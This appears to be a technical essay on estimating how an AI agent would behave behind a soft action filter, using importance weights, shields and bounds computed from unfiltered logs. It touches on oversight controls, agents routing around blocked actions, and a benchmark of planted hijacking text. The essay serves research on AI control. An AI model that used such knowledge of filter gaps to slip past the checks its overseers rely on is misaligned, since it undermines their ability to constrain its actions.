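# Predicting how an agent would behave under a soft action filter from its unfiltered logs

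## The prediction problem and the kinds of filter

An action filter is software that sits between an AI agent and the things the agent can affect. The agent proposes an action, such as running a shell command, sending an email or turning a steering wheel, and the filter determines whether it goes ahead. Many filters are strict, meaning that a given action in a given situation either always passes or never does. A soft action filter instead lets actions through with some probability, so risky actions become rarer without disappearing. The agent's operator would like to know the effects of such a filter before switching it on, but usually has only evidence from before there was a filter.

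Suppose a company has logs from ten thousand runs of a coding agent that worked without an action filter. A minority of those runs ended in deleted files or leaked credentials. An engineer proposes three filters, which differ in how strictly they treat commands that delete or overwrite things. For each filter, the company wants to predict the share of runs in which something harmful will happen, the share of tasks the agent will still finish, and the firing rate, which is how often the filter will reject a proposed action. A live trial could measure all of these, but it would expose users to any filter that turns out to be bad. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) study nearly this situation in *AGENT-RISK*, and they start from the logs to avoid that exposure. Few others have studied this exact problem. Most of the useful mathematics comes from off-policy evaluation, which estimates the results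 of one way of acting from data collected under another.

### Runs, returns and the importance weight

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. At each step the agent observes a state s and draws an action a with probability π(a|s), where π is the agent's policy. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. For a language-model agent, the state therefore has to include everything that influences the next proposed action or its effects, such as the conversation so far, the files on disk and the output of earlier commands. A run is the whole sequence of states and actions. Each step earns a reward, and the return of the run is the sum of its rewards. Later rewards are often discounted, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026).

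The company's three numbers are each an average return under a different scoring rule. If a run scores 1 when it contains harm and 0 otherwise, the average return is the harm rate. If it scores 1 when the task is finished and 0 otherwise, the average is the success rate. If its score is the number of rejections, the average is how many times the filter fires per run.

The policy that produced the logs is the unrestricted policy, π(a|s). The same agent acting through a filter follows a restricted policy, π⁺(a|s). For a single decision with reward r(s,a), the link between them is one line of algebra:

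Σₐ π⁺(a|s) r(s,a) = Σₐ π(a|s) · [π⁺(a|s) / π(a|s)] · r(s,a)

The left side is the average reward under the filter, which nobody has observed. The right side is an average over actions the unfiltered agent took, each multiplied by the ratio in brackets, called the importance weight. Each logged instance of an action counts half if the filter would make that action half as likely, and three times if the filter would make it three times as likely. The method needs overlap, meaning that any action the filtered agent might take must have some chance of appearing in the logs, because an action with no logged instances can't be reweighted. For a run of many steps, the weights must be multiplied together, which creates further problems.

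### Four things a filter can do with a rejected action

A soft action filter accepts action a in state s with probability f(s,a). A hard filter is the special case in which f is always 0 or 1. The simplest soft filter modifies a hard filter to let forbidden actions through with a small probability ε. A filter also needs a rule for what happens when it rejects an action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning (2022)*, a survey of hard filters, distinguishes replacing the unsafe action, projecting it onto the closest safe one, and masking, which lets the agent choose only among safe actions in the first place. For soft filters and for agents that read text, it is more useful to divide filters into four kinds.

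A filter can reject and resample, which means it discards the proposed action and samples another from the agent in the same state until one passes. For a hard filter, masking gives the same action distribution, provided that the remaining actions keep their relative probabilities.

The filter can also replace a rejected action with a fallback. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods, including Model Predictive Shielding, which simulates a short stretch of the agent's own control followed by a known backup manoeuvre. If the simulated path stays safe, the agent keeps control; otherwise, the backup takes over. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) uses the safest available action as the fallback. Its shield estimates risk as a probability, but it is still a hard filter because its acceptance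 rule is deterministic. It passes an action when δ times that action's risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action, so δ = 0.5 permits anything up to twice the minimum risk and blocks the rest.

A third design replaces the proposed action with the nearest permitted one. This makes most sense where actions are quantities, such as steering angles. For example, the filter might change a proposed 30-degree turn to 22 degrees. Backup Control Barrier Functions, another of the methods in Kim and colleagues' comparison, solve a small optimisation problem at every moment to find the permitted control input closest to the one proposed.

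Finally, a filter can block the action and send the agent a message. This is the natural design for language-model agents, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a widely used example. When the classifier blocks an action, the coding agent usually finds another way or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval. The effect of a block therefore depends on how many came before it, so the state has to include both counts.

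### Probabilistic logic shields

A shield is a filter that engineers derive from an explicit safety specification. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, object to the usual hard kind on the ground that safety is a matter of degree and sensors are noisy. Their version starts from a model that gives each action a probability of being safe, and reweights the agent's policy accordingly:

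π⁺(a|s) = P(safe|s,a) π(a|s) / P(safe|s)

The denominator is P(safe|s) = Σₐ P(safe|s,a) π(a|s), the chance that an action drawn from the unrestricted policy is safe. The formula uses Bayes' rule to give the distribution of the agent's action given that the action is safe. The "logic" in the name refers to the safety model, a short program of if-then rules with probabilities attached.

Their example is a car that meets a red light with another vehicle to its right. The unrestricted policy accelerates with probability 0.5, turns right with 0.2, and turns left, brakes or does nothing with 0.1 each. The sensors report an obstacle in front with probability 0.8, on the left with 0.2 and on the right with 0.5. Yang later worked the numbers through for a general audience in AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023). There the rules are that accelerating into an obstacle causes a crash with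 probability 0.9, and turning into one does so with probability 0.4. Accelerating therefore crashes with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and is safe with probability 0.28. A left turn is safe with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92 and a right turn with 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.80, while braking and doing nothing are safe for certain. Averaging over the policy,

P(safe|s) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.592

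and the shielded chance of accelerating is 0.5 × 0.28 / 0.592, or about 0.24, down from 0.5. Turning right becomes *more* likely, 0.27 against 0.2, because it is safer than the agent's average proposal even though it is risky in itself.

Yang and colleagues prove that this reweighting never lowers the probability of a safe action as the model measures it. With a little algebra, their proof also gives the size of the gain, which is the variance of the safety scores across the agent's own proposals divided by their mean. Here the gain is 0.171, which raises the probability of safety from 0.592 to 0.763. A shield that gave every action the same score would change nothing. Chatterji and Acar (2024) point out in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that unsafe actions still occur occasionally and that the improvement holds in expectation, not at every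 step.

Nothing in the formula mentions rejection, but a reject-and-resample filter produces exactly the same distribution. Set f(s,a) = P(safe|s,a). The chance that the agent proposes a and the filter accepts it on the first try is π(a|s) f(s,a). The chance that the first proposal passes at all, whatever it is, is the pass rate

Z(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) f(s,a)

For action a to go through on the third try, two proposals must fail first, which has probability (1 − Z)² π(a|s) f(s,a). Adding up over every possible number of failures gives a geometric series:

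π(a|s) f(s,a) · [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = π(a|s) f(s,a) / Z(s)

This is the shield formula with Z(s) in place of P(safe|s). Yang and colleagues give the hard-filter case. The argument holds only if the pass rate is above zero and every new proposal comes from the same π(a|s), so the agent must not learn that its last attempt failed.

The importance weight is now f(s,a)/Z(s), which equals 0.28/0.592 = 0.473 for accelerating, 1.554 for a left turn and 1.351 for a right turn. Suppose a log holds 1,000 visits to this junction and the safety model is correct. On average, 360 of the 500 accelerations crash, along with 8 of the 100 left turns and 40 of the 200 right turns, for a crash rate of 40.8%. Multiplying each crash by its weight lowers the total to about 237, so the unfiltered log alone gives an estimated crash rate of 23.7% under the filter. This matches the 0.763 above, since 1 − 0.237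 = 0.763.

### The same f, different behaviour

The other designs lead to different predictions from the same acceptance probabilities. The table applies three of them to the driving example. The figures outside the resampling column come from simple arithmetic on the published inputs. The fallback action is "brake". For the nearest permitted action, an action counts as permitted only if it is certain to pass, and distances between actions are based on the control settings from Yang and colleagues' car-racing experiment. By that measure, doing nothing is the closest permitted action to both accelerating and turning.

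| Action | Unrestricted π | Acceptance f | Reject and resample | Fallback: brake | Nearest permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.100 | 1.00 | 0.169 | 0.100 | 0.508 |
| Accelerate | 0.500 | 0.28 | 0.236 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Brake | 0.100 | 1.00 | 0.169 | 0.508 | 0.100 |
| Turn left | 0.100 | 0.92 | 0.155 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| Turn right | 0.200 | 0.80 | 0.270 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

The modelled chance of a crash is 0.24 under resampling and 0.14 under either kind of substitution, because substitution moves all the rejected probability to an action that is perfectly safe under the rules. The two substitutions get the same one-step score, but one leaves the car stopped at the light and the other leaves it rolling towards the light. The score does not measure how this difference affects what happens next.

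The firing rate also depends on the design. In every column, the filter rejects the first proposal with probability 0.408. Resampling allows further rejections, so it averages 1/0.592 − 1, or about 0.69, firings per decision. The designs respond differently to the scale of f, too. Halving every acceptance probability leaves the resampling column unchanged because the factor cancels, though the agent needs more attempts. With a fallback, the same change raises braking from 0.508 to 0.754.

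The table has no column for blocking with a message because the example doesn't give the distribution of what the agent would propose after a refusal. The agent would receive a refusal on 40.8% of visits, and ignoring its second proposal can reverse a decision. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, a gate refused risky commands and let the agent try again. Treating each refusal as the end of the run gave a predicted harm rate of 0.2445, but the live rate was 0.288. With a ceiling of 0.25, an operator relying on the prediction would have approved a gate that exceeded the ceiling in live runs.

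### What the logs must contain

An operator who may want to evaluate a filter later has to record five things at each step.

- The state, or enough to reconstruct it.
- The action the agent proposed, which is not always the one that ran. If some older filter was already in place, a log of executed actions hides what it rejected. Zhao and colleagues advise logging under the most permissive gate that is safe.
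- The probability of that action under π. The pass rate Z(s) takes more: either probabilities for all the alternatives or extra proposals drawn from the agent in the same state. A language-model agent can propose an enormous number of different commands, so in practice extra draws may be the only option.
- The outcome, with its timing.
- Every input to the filter, such as a risk score from a monitoring model, the user's permissions or a running count of earlier blocks.

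Predicting the effect of a filter that stops runs requires knowing when harm occurred, which is easy to overlook. Zhao and colleagues give a toy run of four commands with risk scores 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and a gate that ends the run at any score above 0.94. The gate would stop this run at the third command, preventing harm that occurred at the fourth but not harm that occurred at the second. A log that records only "harm occurred" does not distinguish these cases. They prove more generally that a log determines the predictable part of a filter's effect if and only if runs that contribute differently to that part always look different in the log. Collecting more runs does not help if the log lacks the necessary field. On 300 runs of a coding agent, per-step harm records let them certify a harm rate of at most 0.064 for a stopping gate. Without those records, the lowest upper bound they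 could certify was 0.159.

Logs can omit some fields if they can be recomputed later. Rerunning the monitoring model reproduced all 3,589 risk scores in the same test, and in an airline-booking environment a checker run over the logged calls recovered the timing of harm in all 1,200 cases. Action probabilities are harder to recover afterwards. Zhao and colleagues note that the standard replay and weighting methods rely on randomised logging, which their own logs lack. Many real deployments probably lack it too.

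### Why labelling accuracy does not answer the question

Developers can already use their logs to measure how well each filter tells bad actions from good ones, but that isn't enough to predict how the agent would behave under the filter. *RePolicy* (2026), for instance, has a range of safety classifiers label the same 7,369 recorded trajectories as safe or unsafe, without executing or changing anything in them. This is a fair comparison of classifiers, but a trajectory's label can depend on how it ended, which isn't yet known when a filter has to act at the third step. The error rates were also measured in situations that the unrestricted agent got into, and a filter changes which situations come up.

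*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that unfiltered logs are not always enough to predict an agent's behavior under a filter. The proof compares two agents, each with a two-step task. Their unfiltered logs have identical statistics, and the filter labels their actions with identical accuracy. When the filter blocks a harmful first step, one agent ends the task safely and the other proposes another violation, so stopping all harm takes more intervention for the second agent. This difference can't be detected from unfiltered logs because they contain no blocks. No method using only unfiltered runs and the filter's scores can therefore work for every system in a class that includes both agents.

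The problem also occurs beyond the two-step case. Ray reran 389 tasks with and without a fairly light filter, in a benchmark where text is planted to hijack the agent. The filter removed 29 successful attacks, and 22 new ones appeared. Ordinary variation between runs could account for some of the 22, but a count of correctly labelled actions would have missed all of them. *The Replay Gap (2026)* reports a similar failure when experimenters switched models partway through a run. Predictions pieced together from logs were wrong about every outcome relevant to task success.

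A filter can increase harm even when it has perfect information about the current step. In Yang and colleagues' car-racing experiments, agents trained with a hard shield and perfect sensors ended training with more violations than agents trained without a shield. On a normalised scale, the figures were 0.84 against 0.60 on one track and 0.67 against 0.55 on the other. The sensors did not capture the car's inertia, so an action could pass the check and still carry the car onto the grass a moment later. Those agents learned with the shield in place, so the result is an imperfect guide to what happens when a filter is added to an already trained agent, though the car would have inertia in either case.

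Ray's impossibility result depends on the agent being free to respond to a block in ways that never appear in the logs. If the filter resamples from the same state without the agent's knowledge, the agent can't respond to the block, so the logs determine much more about how it would behave under the filter.

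## What the logs determine exactly

Given enough logs, an operator can work out how an agent would behave under a filter without running the two together, provided that everything the filtered agent might do has a known, finite importance weight. The weight depends on what the filter does with a rejected action, so each filter design needs its own formula. The formulas below come from simple algebra on the designs already described.

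### Weights for a single decision

For a filter that rejects and resamples, the weight f(s,a)/Z(s) is at most 1/Z(s). If the filter passes at least half of the agent's proposals in every state, every action's weight is therefore at most 2.

With a fallback, an action can go ahead in two ways. The agent may propose it and the filter accept it, which has probability π(a|s) f(s,a). Or the filter may reject the proposal, with probability 1 − Z(s), and substitute a. Write b(a|s) for the probability that the substitute is a. If there is only one fallback action, b is 1 for that action and 0 for all others. Then

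π⁺(a|s) = π(a|s) f(s,a) + (1 − Z(s)) b(a|s)

and dividing by π(a|s) gives the weight:

w(s,a) = f(s,a) + (1 − Z(s)) · b(a|s) / π(a|s)

In the driving example, accelerating has a weight of 0.28 and braking 1 + 0.408/0.1 = 5.08. Reweighting the crashes in the earlier log of 1,000 visits gives 360 × 0.28 + 8 × 0.92 + 40 × 0.80 ≈ 140 crashes, which matches the crash probability of 0.14 in the table.

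A filter that moves a rejected action to the nearest permitted one has a similar weight, except that the substitute now depends on the proposal. The second term becomes a sum over every action a′ whose nearest permitted neighbour is a:

w(s,a) = f(s,a) + Σ π(a′|s) [1 − f(s,a′)] / π(a|s)

Reweighting the logs works for a short list of actions, but it fails for continuous ones. If the filter reduces every steering angle above 22 degrees to exactly 22, the filtered car will often steer at exactly 22. An unfiltered agent that draws its angles from a smooth distribution almost never does, so its logs contain no instances to reweight.

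In both substitution designs, the weight multiplies the outcome of the executed action, not the proposed one. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about learned estimates of an action's long-run value. These estimates describe the filtered system if they are trained on executed actions, but generally not if they are trained only on proposed actions, unless the two are always the same.

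Real resampling filters usually limit the number of attempts. Suppose the filter allows n proposals and then uses a fallback. All n fail with probability (1 − Z)ⁿ, so the weight is

w(s,a) = [f(s,a) / Z(s)] · [1 − (1 − Z(s))ⁿ] + (1 − Z(s))ⁿ · b(a|s) / π(a|s)

With one attempt, the weight is given by the fallback formula, and with unlimited attempts it is f/Z. The weight for braking is 5.08 with one attempt, 2.25 with three, and 1.69 with unlimited attempts.

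No such formula exists for a filter that blocks the action and sends the agent a message. Unfiltered logs contain no refusals, so the overlap condition fails for everything the agent does after the filter first blocks an action.

### From one decision to a whole run

The probability of a whole run under the unrestricted policy is a long product. It starts with the probability of the initial state. Each step then contributes the probability that the agent chose its action, π(aₜ|sₜ), and the probability that the environment responded as it did. The filter changes only the agent's factors. Dividing the run's probability with the filter by its probability without it cancels everything else:

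W = w(s₀,a₀) · w(s₁,a₁) · … · w(s_T,a_T)

The operator doesn't need to know how likely a command was to crash a server, because that probability appears in both products and cancels out. To estimate the harm rate or the success rate under the filter, the operator multiplies each logged run's score by its W and averages over all runs.

Any step at which the filter would accept every possible proposal has a weight of exactly 1. If a coding agent issues 60 commands in a run and the filter could have rejected a proposal at only two of those steps, only those two affect W. Suppose the agent overwrote a file at one of them, with f = 0.5 and Z = 0.8, which gives a weight of 0.625. At the other, it ran a harmless command with f = 1 and Z = 0.6, which gives a weight of 1.667. W is then 1.04, so this run is about as likely with the filter as without it. When more steps have weights other than 1, W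 can be much further from 1, which makes the estimates noisier.

For hard filters, this formula already exists in research on text generation, where each "action" is the next token, a word or piece of a word. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) study software that forces a language model's output into a required format by removing forbidden tokens at each step. They show that a valid text's probability with the filter is its probability without the filter divided by the product of the pass rates at each step. They call the pass rate "feasible mass".

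### Four assumptions behind the weights

The operator must know the filter well enough to compute f for every logged action and Z for every state where the filter could fire. For a language model, Z usually has to be estimated from extra proposals. For a fallback filter, the share of extra proposals that pass can replace Z, because Z enters the weight linearly and the errors average out. Resampling divides by Z, so the same substitution would overstate the weight on average. The operator can instead restore the logged state, draw fresh proposals until one passes the filter, and count the draws. The average count is exactly 1/Z, so f times the count is correct on average, though the extra randomness makes each weight noisier.

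The agent's policy π(a|s) must also stay the same as the one that produced the logs, even after the filter has rejected hundreds of its proposals. An agent that doesn't adapt can behave clumsily. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier control studies in which an agent unaware of its filter repeatedly attempted unsafe actions. The paper proves that training with a suitable filter in place leads to the best policy that respects the safety constraint. Retraining may therefore be a good idea, but it makes the old logs a poor guide to the agent's behaviour. Yang and colleagues note that the underlying policy an agent learns with their shield is unlikely to match the one it would have learned without it.

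The environment must respond to each action as it did in the logs. Resampling takes time, so the filtered agent may miss a deadline that the logged agent met. The environment may also respond differently when agents share resources. If two coding agents work in one repository, a filter on one changes the files that the other finds. Statisticians call this interference, and *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions* (Kennedy, 2018) gives it as an example of how a similar assumption fails in studies of people.

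Finally, nothing outside the log may influence both the agent's choice and the outcome. For example, an agent might ask the user for help mainly when a task is already going badly. If the log leaves out the signs of trouble, asking for help will look like a cause of failure, and any filter that uses it as a fallback will look worse than it is. This assumption is often doubtful in medical data, since doctors notice things they never write down. It is easier to satisfy for a language model. If the log contains the model's entire input, the only other influence on its choice is the random draw that selects each token, which is independent of the state of the world. The assumption fails if the operator keeps only a summary of the input.

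### When the fallback is rare or missing

A finite weight can still be too large to be useful. For example, in some state an agent might choose a safe action with probability 0.9, a risky one with probability 0.099 and the fallback with probability 0.001. The filter replaces 80% of risky proposals and accepts everything else. The pass rate is 0.9 + 0.099 × 0.2 + 0.001 = 0.9208, so the filter replaces the proposed action on 7.92% of visits to that state.

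| Action | Unrestricted π | Acceptance f | Restricted π⁺ with fallback | Weight with fallback | Weight with resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.900 | 1.0 | 0.9000 | 1.0 | 1.09 |
| Risky | 0.099 | 0.2 | 0.0198 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| Fallback | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.0802 | 80.2 | 1.09 |

A log of 1,000 visits to this state contains one use of the fallback on average, and that one visit has to represent about 80. If it went badly, the filter looks dangerous. The log also has a 37% chance of containing no use of the fallback, in which case the estimate leaves out 8% of what the filtered agent would do. Resampling with the same acceptance probabilities avoids this problem because it never makes a rare action common.

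Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental causal effects*, warn against reading too much into the apparent gain from replacing the noisy weight with a smoother prediction. They argue that when the data barely cover a scenario, high variance is an appropriate signal of uncertainty, and that simple regression hides this uncertainty by extrapolating.

If the logged probability of the fallback is exactly zero, more data will not help. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, derive the resulting error for single decisions such as choosing a recommendation. In this setting, their formula is

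estimate − truth = −E[ Σ π⁺(a|s) r(s,a) ]

where the sum covers the actions that have no chance of appearing in the logs for state s, r(s,a) is the average score of an action, and E averages over states. The weighted estimate in effect gives every missing action a score of zero.

Suppose the agent takes the safe action 90% of the time, the risky one 10% and the fallback never. The filter changes these rates to 90%, 2% and 8%. Suppose also that the safe action never causes harm, the risky one does 30% of the time and the fallback does 5% of the time. The true harm rate under the filter is then 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.08 × 0.05 = 1.0%. The weighted logs give only 0.6% because they contain no fallback actions, so the filter looks safer than it is. If the agent still finishes 90% of its tasks after a fallback, the estimated success rate is also 7.2 percentage points too low, which makes the filter look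 less useful than it is.

The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of scoring. If the operator scores each visit 1 for *no* harm, the weighted average is 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.914, which implies a harm rate of 8.6%. The true rate lies between 0.6% and 8.6%, because one scoring rule counts the missing 8% as harmless and the other counts all of it as harmful. When Sachdeva and colleagues trained policies on partial data about images, ordinary weighting did much worse after they moved the scores from a 0-to-1 scale to a −1-to-0 scale, even though the task was the same.

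They also prove a result that gives a useful check. On average, the mean weight equals 1 minus the share of restricted behaviour that cannot appear in the logs. Here it would be about 0.92, which reveals the missing 8%. The check is much less helpful when the fallback is rare but not absent. In the table's example, the mean weight over 1,000 visits has a standard error of about 0.08, as large as the gap the check is meant to detect.

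The easiest remedy is to choose a fallback that the agent already uses more often. If the agent used the fallback on 10% of visits and took the risky action on another 10%, the weight would be 1 + 0.08/0.1 = 1.8. Where no such fallback is suitable, some live data is hard to avoid. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) concludes that offline data alone cannot remove a large error of this kind unless the analyst has already learned from the logs how every action scores. It proposes live exploration only for actions that the logs do not cover well. For a filter, this would mean testing the fallback on its own in the states where the filter would use it, which is a smaller experiment than deploying the whole filter.

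### Interventions that shift the odds

Resampling filters avoid the overlap problem for a reason that statisticians worked out in a different setting. A typical medical or social study compares what would happen if everyone received some treatment with what would happen if no one did. That comparison needs data on people of every kind both with and without the treatment, which may be impossible to get. Bonvini and colleagues use the example of health services for people on probation. Some have to attend as a condition of their probation, so there is no data on what similar people do without the services.

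Kennedy proposed a gentler question: what would happen if everyone's *odds* of treatment changed by the same factor? Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a person's current probability of treatment is π, multiplying the odds by a chosen number δ gives a new probability of

q = δπ / (δπ + 1 − π)

With δ = 1.5, a 50% chance becomes 60% and a 5% chance becomes 7.3%. A probability of 0 or 1 doesn't change, so the intervention never gives a person a treatment they had no chance of receiving. Kennedy's estimates therefore need no overlap assumption, though they still depend on there being no interference and no unrecorded common causes.

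*Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues, 2023) gives the weights for this kind of intervention as δ/(δπ + 1 − π) for treated people and 1/(δπ + 1 − π) for untreated people. A soft action filter has the same weights if it accepts a risky action with probability δ, accepts everything else, and resamples after a rejection. Its pass rate is Z = δπ + 1 − π, so f/Z is δ/Z for risky actions and 1/Z for all others. The paper doesn't discuss AI agents, but the algebra carries over. The paper also lets δ vary from person to person, just as a filter's f can vary from state to state.

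Overlap holds for every resampling filter, whatever its acceptance probabilities, because the filter can only select from the agent's own proposals. Any action possible under the filter could therefore also have appeared in the logs. Fallback filters don't guarantee overlap because they move probability to an action the agent may never have chosen.

However, resampling works least well where the agent is most likely to choose the risky action. An acceptance probability of 0.2 divides the odds of that action by five in every state. If the agent would take the action 9.9% of the time, resampling cuts this to about 2.2%. If the agent would take it 90% of the time, resampling cuts this only to 64%, whereas a fallback would cut it to 18%. An agent that always proposes the same action will repeat it until the filter accepts it. This matters for language models, which operators can set to always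 choose the most probable token.

Kennedy's approach can also be used to examine many filters at once. A study with ten yes-or-no treatment decisions has 1,024 possible treatment sequences. Kennedy calculates that even a simple randomised trial would need nearly 12,000 patients to have less than a 1% chance of missing any of them. Multiplying the odds of treatment by a common factor δ avoids this problem, because it gives one curve of average outcome against δ, however many decisions there are. An operator can draw the same kind of curve from agent logs, plotting the estimated harm rate against the acceptance probability for risky actions.

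### Why deleting the rejected runs gives the wrong answer

The operator could avoid the work of computing weights by applying the filter to the logs, deleting every run that contains a rejected action and averaging the rest. However, the remaining runs are not in general a sample of filtered behaviour, even though they contain only actions that the filter accepted.

Suppose an agent's first move is left or right with equal probability, and a hard filter accepts both. The filter rejects nothing after a left turn, but it rejects 80% of what the agent proposes next after a right turn. Of 1,000 logged runs, 500 go left and all survive, while 500 go right and only 100 survive. Runs that went left therefore make up 500 of the 600 surviving runs, or 83%.

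The filtered agent would still go left half of the time. The filter doesn't affect the first move, and when it rejects a proposal after a right turn, the agent draws another from where it is rather than going back to turn left. The importance weights give the right answer because each surviving right-hand run has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so 100 of them count as 500.

The error can make a filter look much safer than it is. If 1% of left-hand runs and 10% of surviving right-hand runs end in harm, the shortcut gives a harm rate of 15/600 = 2.5%, but the correct rate is 5.5%. Deletion removes the most runs from the situations where the agent's proposals are most dangerous, but the filtered agent will still get into those situations. Single-decision logs have the same problem if they mix states with different pass rates.

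Both methods multiply the probability of a run by the product of its acceptance probabilities. The correct method then divides by the pass rate at each step of that run, while deletion divides every run by the same constant, the overall share of runs that survive. The two agree only if the product of the pass rates is the same for every surviving run. Deletion would be correct for a filter that discards the whole run after a rejection and starts again. A sandbox might allow this, but an agent can't start again after taking actions that can't be undone, such as sending emails.

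Researchers who work on text generation know this discrepancy well, though they usually want the opposite result. Developers who need a language model to produce valid code or correctly formatted data usually use constrained decoding, which removes any token that would make a valid ending impossible and renormalises the probabilities of the rest. This is a hard resampling filter applied to tokens. The developers would prefer the distribution that comes from generating whole texts and discarding the invalid ones. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls that method the simplest unbiased one, but it becomes impractical when almost every text is invalid.

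*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between discarding invalid strings and constrained decoding with strings of five binary digits. A string that starts with 1 may continue in any way, but one that starts with 0 must be 00000, so there are 17 valid strings. If the model picks each digit at random, discarding invalid strings leaves each valid one with probability 1/17. Constrained decoding produces 00000 half of the time, because the first digit is 0 half of the time and the filter then forces the rest.

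An agent behind an action filter actually goes through the step-by-step process, so 1/2 is the correct prediction. Deleting runs gives 1/17, which is wrong for the agent. In text generation, 1/17 is usually the target and 1/2 is the distortion, but *GrammarRL* (2026) treats text similarly to the agent case, with the constrained process itself as the policy to train.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves that the two distributions agree at a given step exactly when every token the filter allows has the same chance of leading to a valid text under the unfiltered model. The more these chances differ, the larger the possible distortion. In the driving version, a left turn always leads to a surviving run and a right turn does so only 20% of the time, so the condition fails at the first move.

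This research also shows how a step-by-step filter can damage an agent's work. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that constrained decoding amplifies improbable outputs because it commits to the beginning of a text even if most of its likely continuations are errors. Reddy and colleagues measured the effect on school-level mathematics problems with answers in a strict format. A small model got 15.2% right with ordinary constrained decoding and 39.0% when it first wrote an unconstrained draft and then produced the formatted answer. An action filter could similarly allow an agent to start a database migration and then reject most of the commands that would complete it. A shield could look further ahead, but Ascari and colleagues note that writing the future steps into a probabilistic logic shield may be cumbersome.

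### A bound that needs no weights

The weights may be unavailable because the operator did not record the action probabilities, the fallback never appears in the logs, or the filter sends messages the agent has never seen. The logs still limit what can happen under the filter, because a filter that never fires during a run does not change that run.

To see why, imagine running the agent twice with the same random numbers, once with the filter and once without. The two runs are identical until the first rejection. If there is no rejection, they are identical to the end. The harm rate under the filter therefore has two parts:

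harm with filter = P(harm and no firing) + P(harm and at least one firing)

The unfiltered logs give the first part directly. The second part is unknown, but it is between zero and the probability that the filter fires at all, which the logs also give.

Suppose the operator replays a hard filter over 1,000 logged runs and it fires in 40 of them. The log contains 12 harmful runs, 3 of which are among the 960 where the filter never fires. Those 3 would stay harmful. If the filter prevented harm in all 40 runs where it fires, the harm rate would fall to 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If all 40 ended in harm, it would rise to 43/1,000, or 4.3%. Sampling error aside, the true harm rate under the filter must lie between these two figures.

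The unfiltered harm rate was 1.2%, so the bound alone can't show that the filter helps. Nine of the 40 affected runs were harmful without the filter, so the filter reduces harm only if fewer than nine in 40 are harmful with it. The same reasoning applies to usefulness. If 700 of the 1,000 unfiltered runs succeeded, including 25 of the 40 affected runs, then the success rate with the filter is between 67.5% and 71.5%.

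Records of when harm occurred can narrow the range. If two of the nine affected harmful runs had already caused harm before the filter first fired, that harm will still happen, and the lower limit rises to 0.5%. A gate that ends the run at the first rejection prevents any later harm, so the rate under that gate is exactly 0.5%.

Under a soft filter, each logged run has a chance F of passing untouched, equal to the product of f over all its actions. The lower limit is the average of F over all runs, counting harmless runs as zero. The upper limit adds the average of 1 − F over all runs, harmless ones included. Suppose each of the 40 affected runs contains one suspicious action, and the filter now accepts such actions 20% of the time. The lower limit becomes (3 + 9 × 0.2)/1,000 = 0.48%. The upper limit adds 40 × 0.8 = 32 possible harmful runs per 1,000, for a total of 3.68%. The range is narrower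 with the softer filter because it changes fewer runs on average.

This bound works for all four filter designs and doesn't require π or Z. It assumes the agent behaves as it did without the filter until the first rejection, so it fails if the operator tells the agent about the filter in advance. The closest published method is Sachdeva and colleagues' option of giving every action missing from the logs the worst possible score. The bound applies similar pessimism to whole runs.

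When the filter sends messages, the unfiltered logs can't narrow the range any further without extra assumptions. Two agents like those in Ray's proof, with matching unfiltered logs but opposite responses to a refusal, could fall at opposite ends of the range. The operator could tell them apart by restoring the 40 affected runs at the point of the first rejection and continuing them with the filter on.

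The width of the range is the probability that the filter fires at least once in a run, so the bounds are most useful when the filter rarely fires and the task is short. If a filter has a 1% chance of firing at each step, it has a 63% chance of firing at least once in a 100-step run, so the bounds on the harm rate are 63 percentage points apart.

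## How variance grows with the number of filtered steps

Importance weights give a single estimate instead of the bound's range, but the estimate gets noisier with every step at which the filter could have changed the agent's choice. After enough such steps, a few logged runs carry almost all the weight. An operator can calculate how severe this will be from the weights, before looking at any outcomes.

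### The second moment of one weight

Under a filter that rejects and resamples, a logged action has the weight w = f(s,a)/Z(s). These weights always average 1 over the agent's proposals, so the noise depends on how far they spread around 1. The usual measure is the second moment, which is the average squared weight. Z(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it comes outside the sum:

E[w²] = Σₐ π(a|s) f(s,a)² / Z(s)² = E[f²] / Z²

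For a hard filter, f is always 0 or 1, so f² = f and E[f²] = Z. The second moment is then 1/Z.

The variance of the weight is its second moment minus 1, which equals Var(f)/Z². A probabilistic logic shield improves safety through the same spread in f. For such a shield, the weight's second moment equals the probability of safety with the shield divided by the probability without it, which in the driving example is 0.763/0.592, or about 1.29. The more the shield improves safety relative to the unshielded agent, the noisier the predictions of shielded behavior from unfiltered logs.

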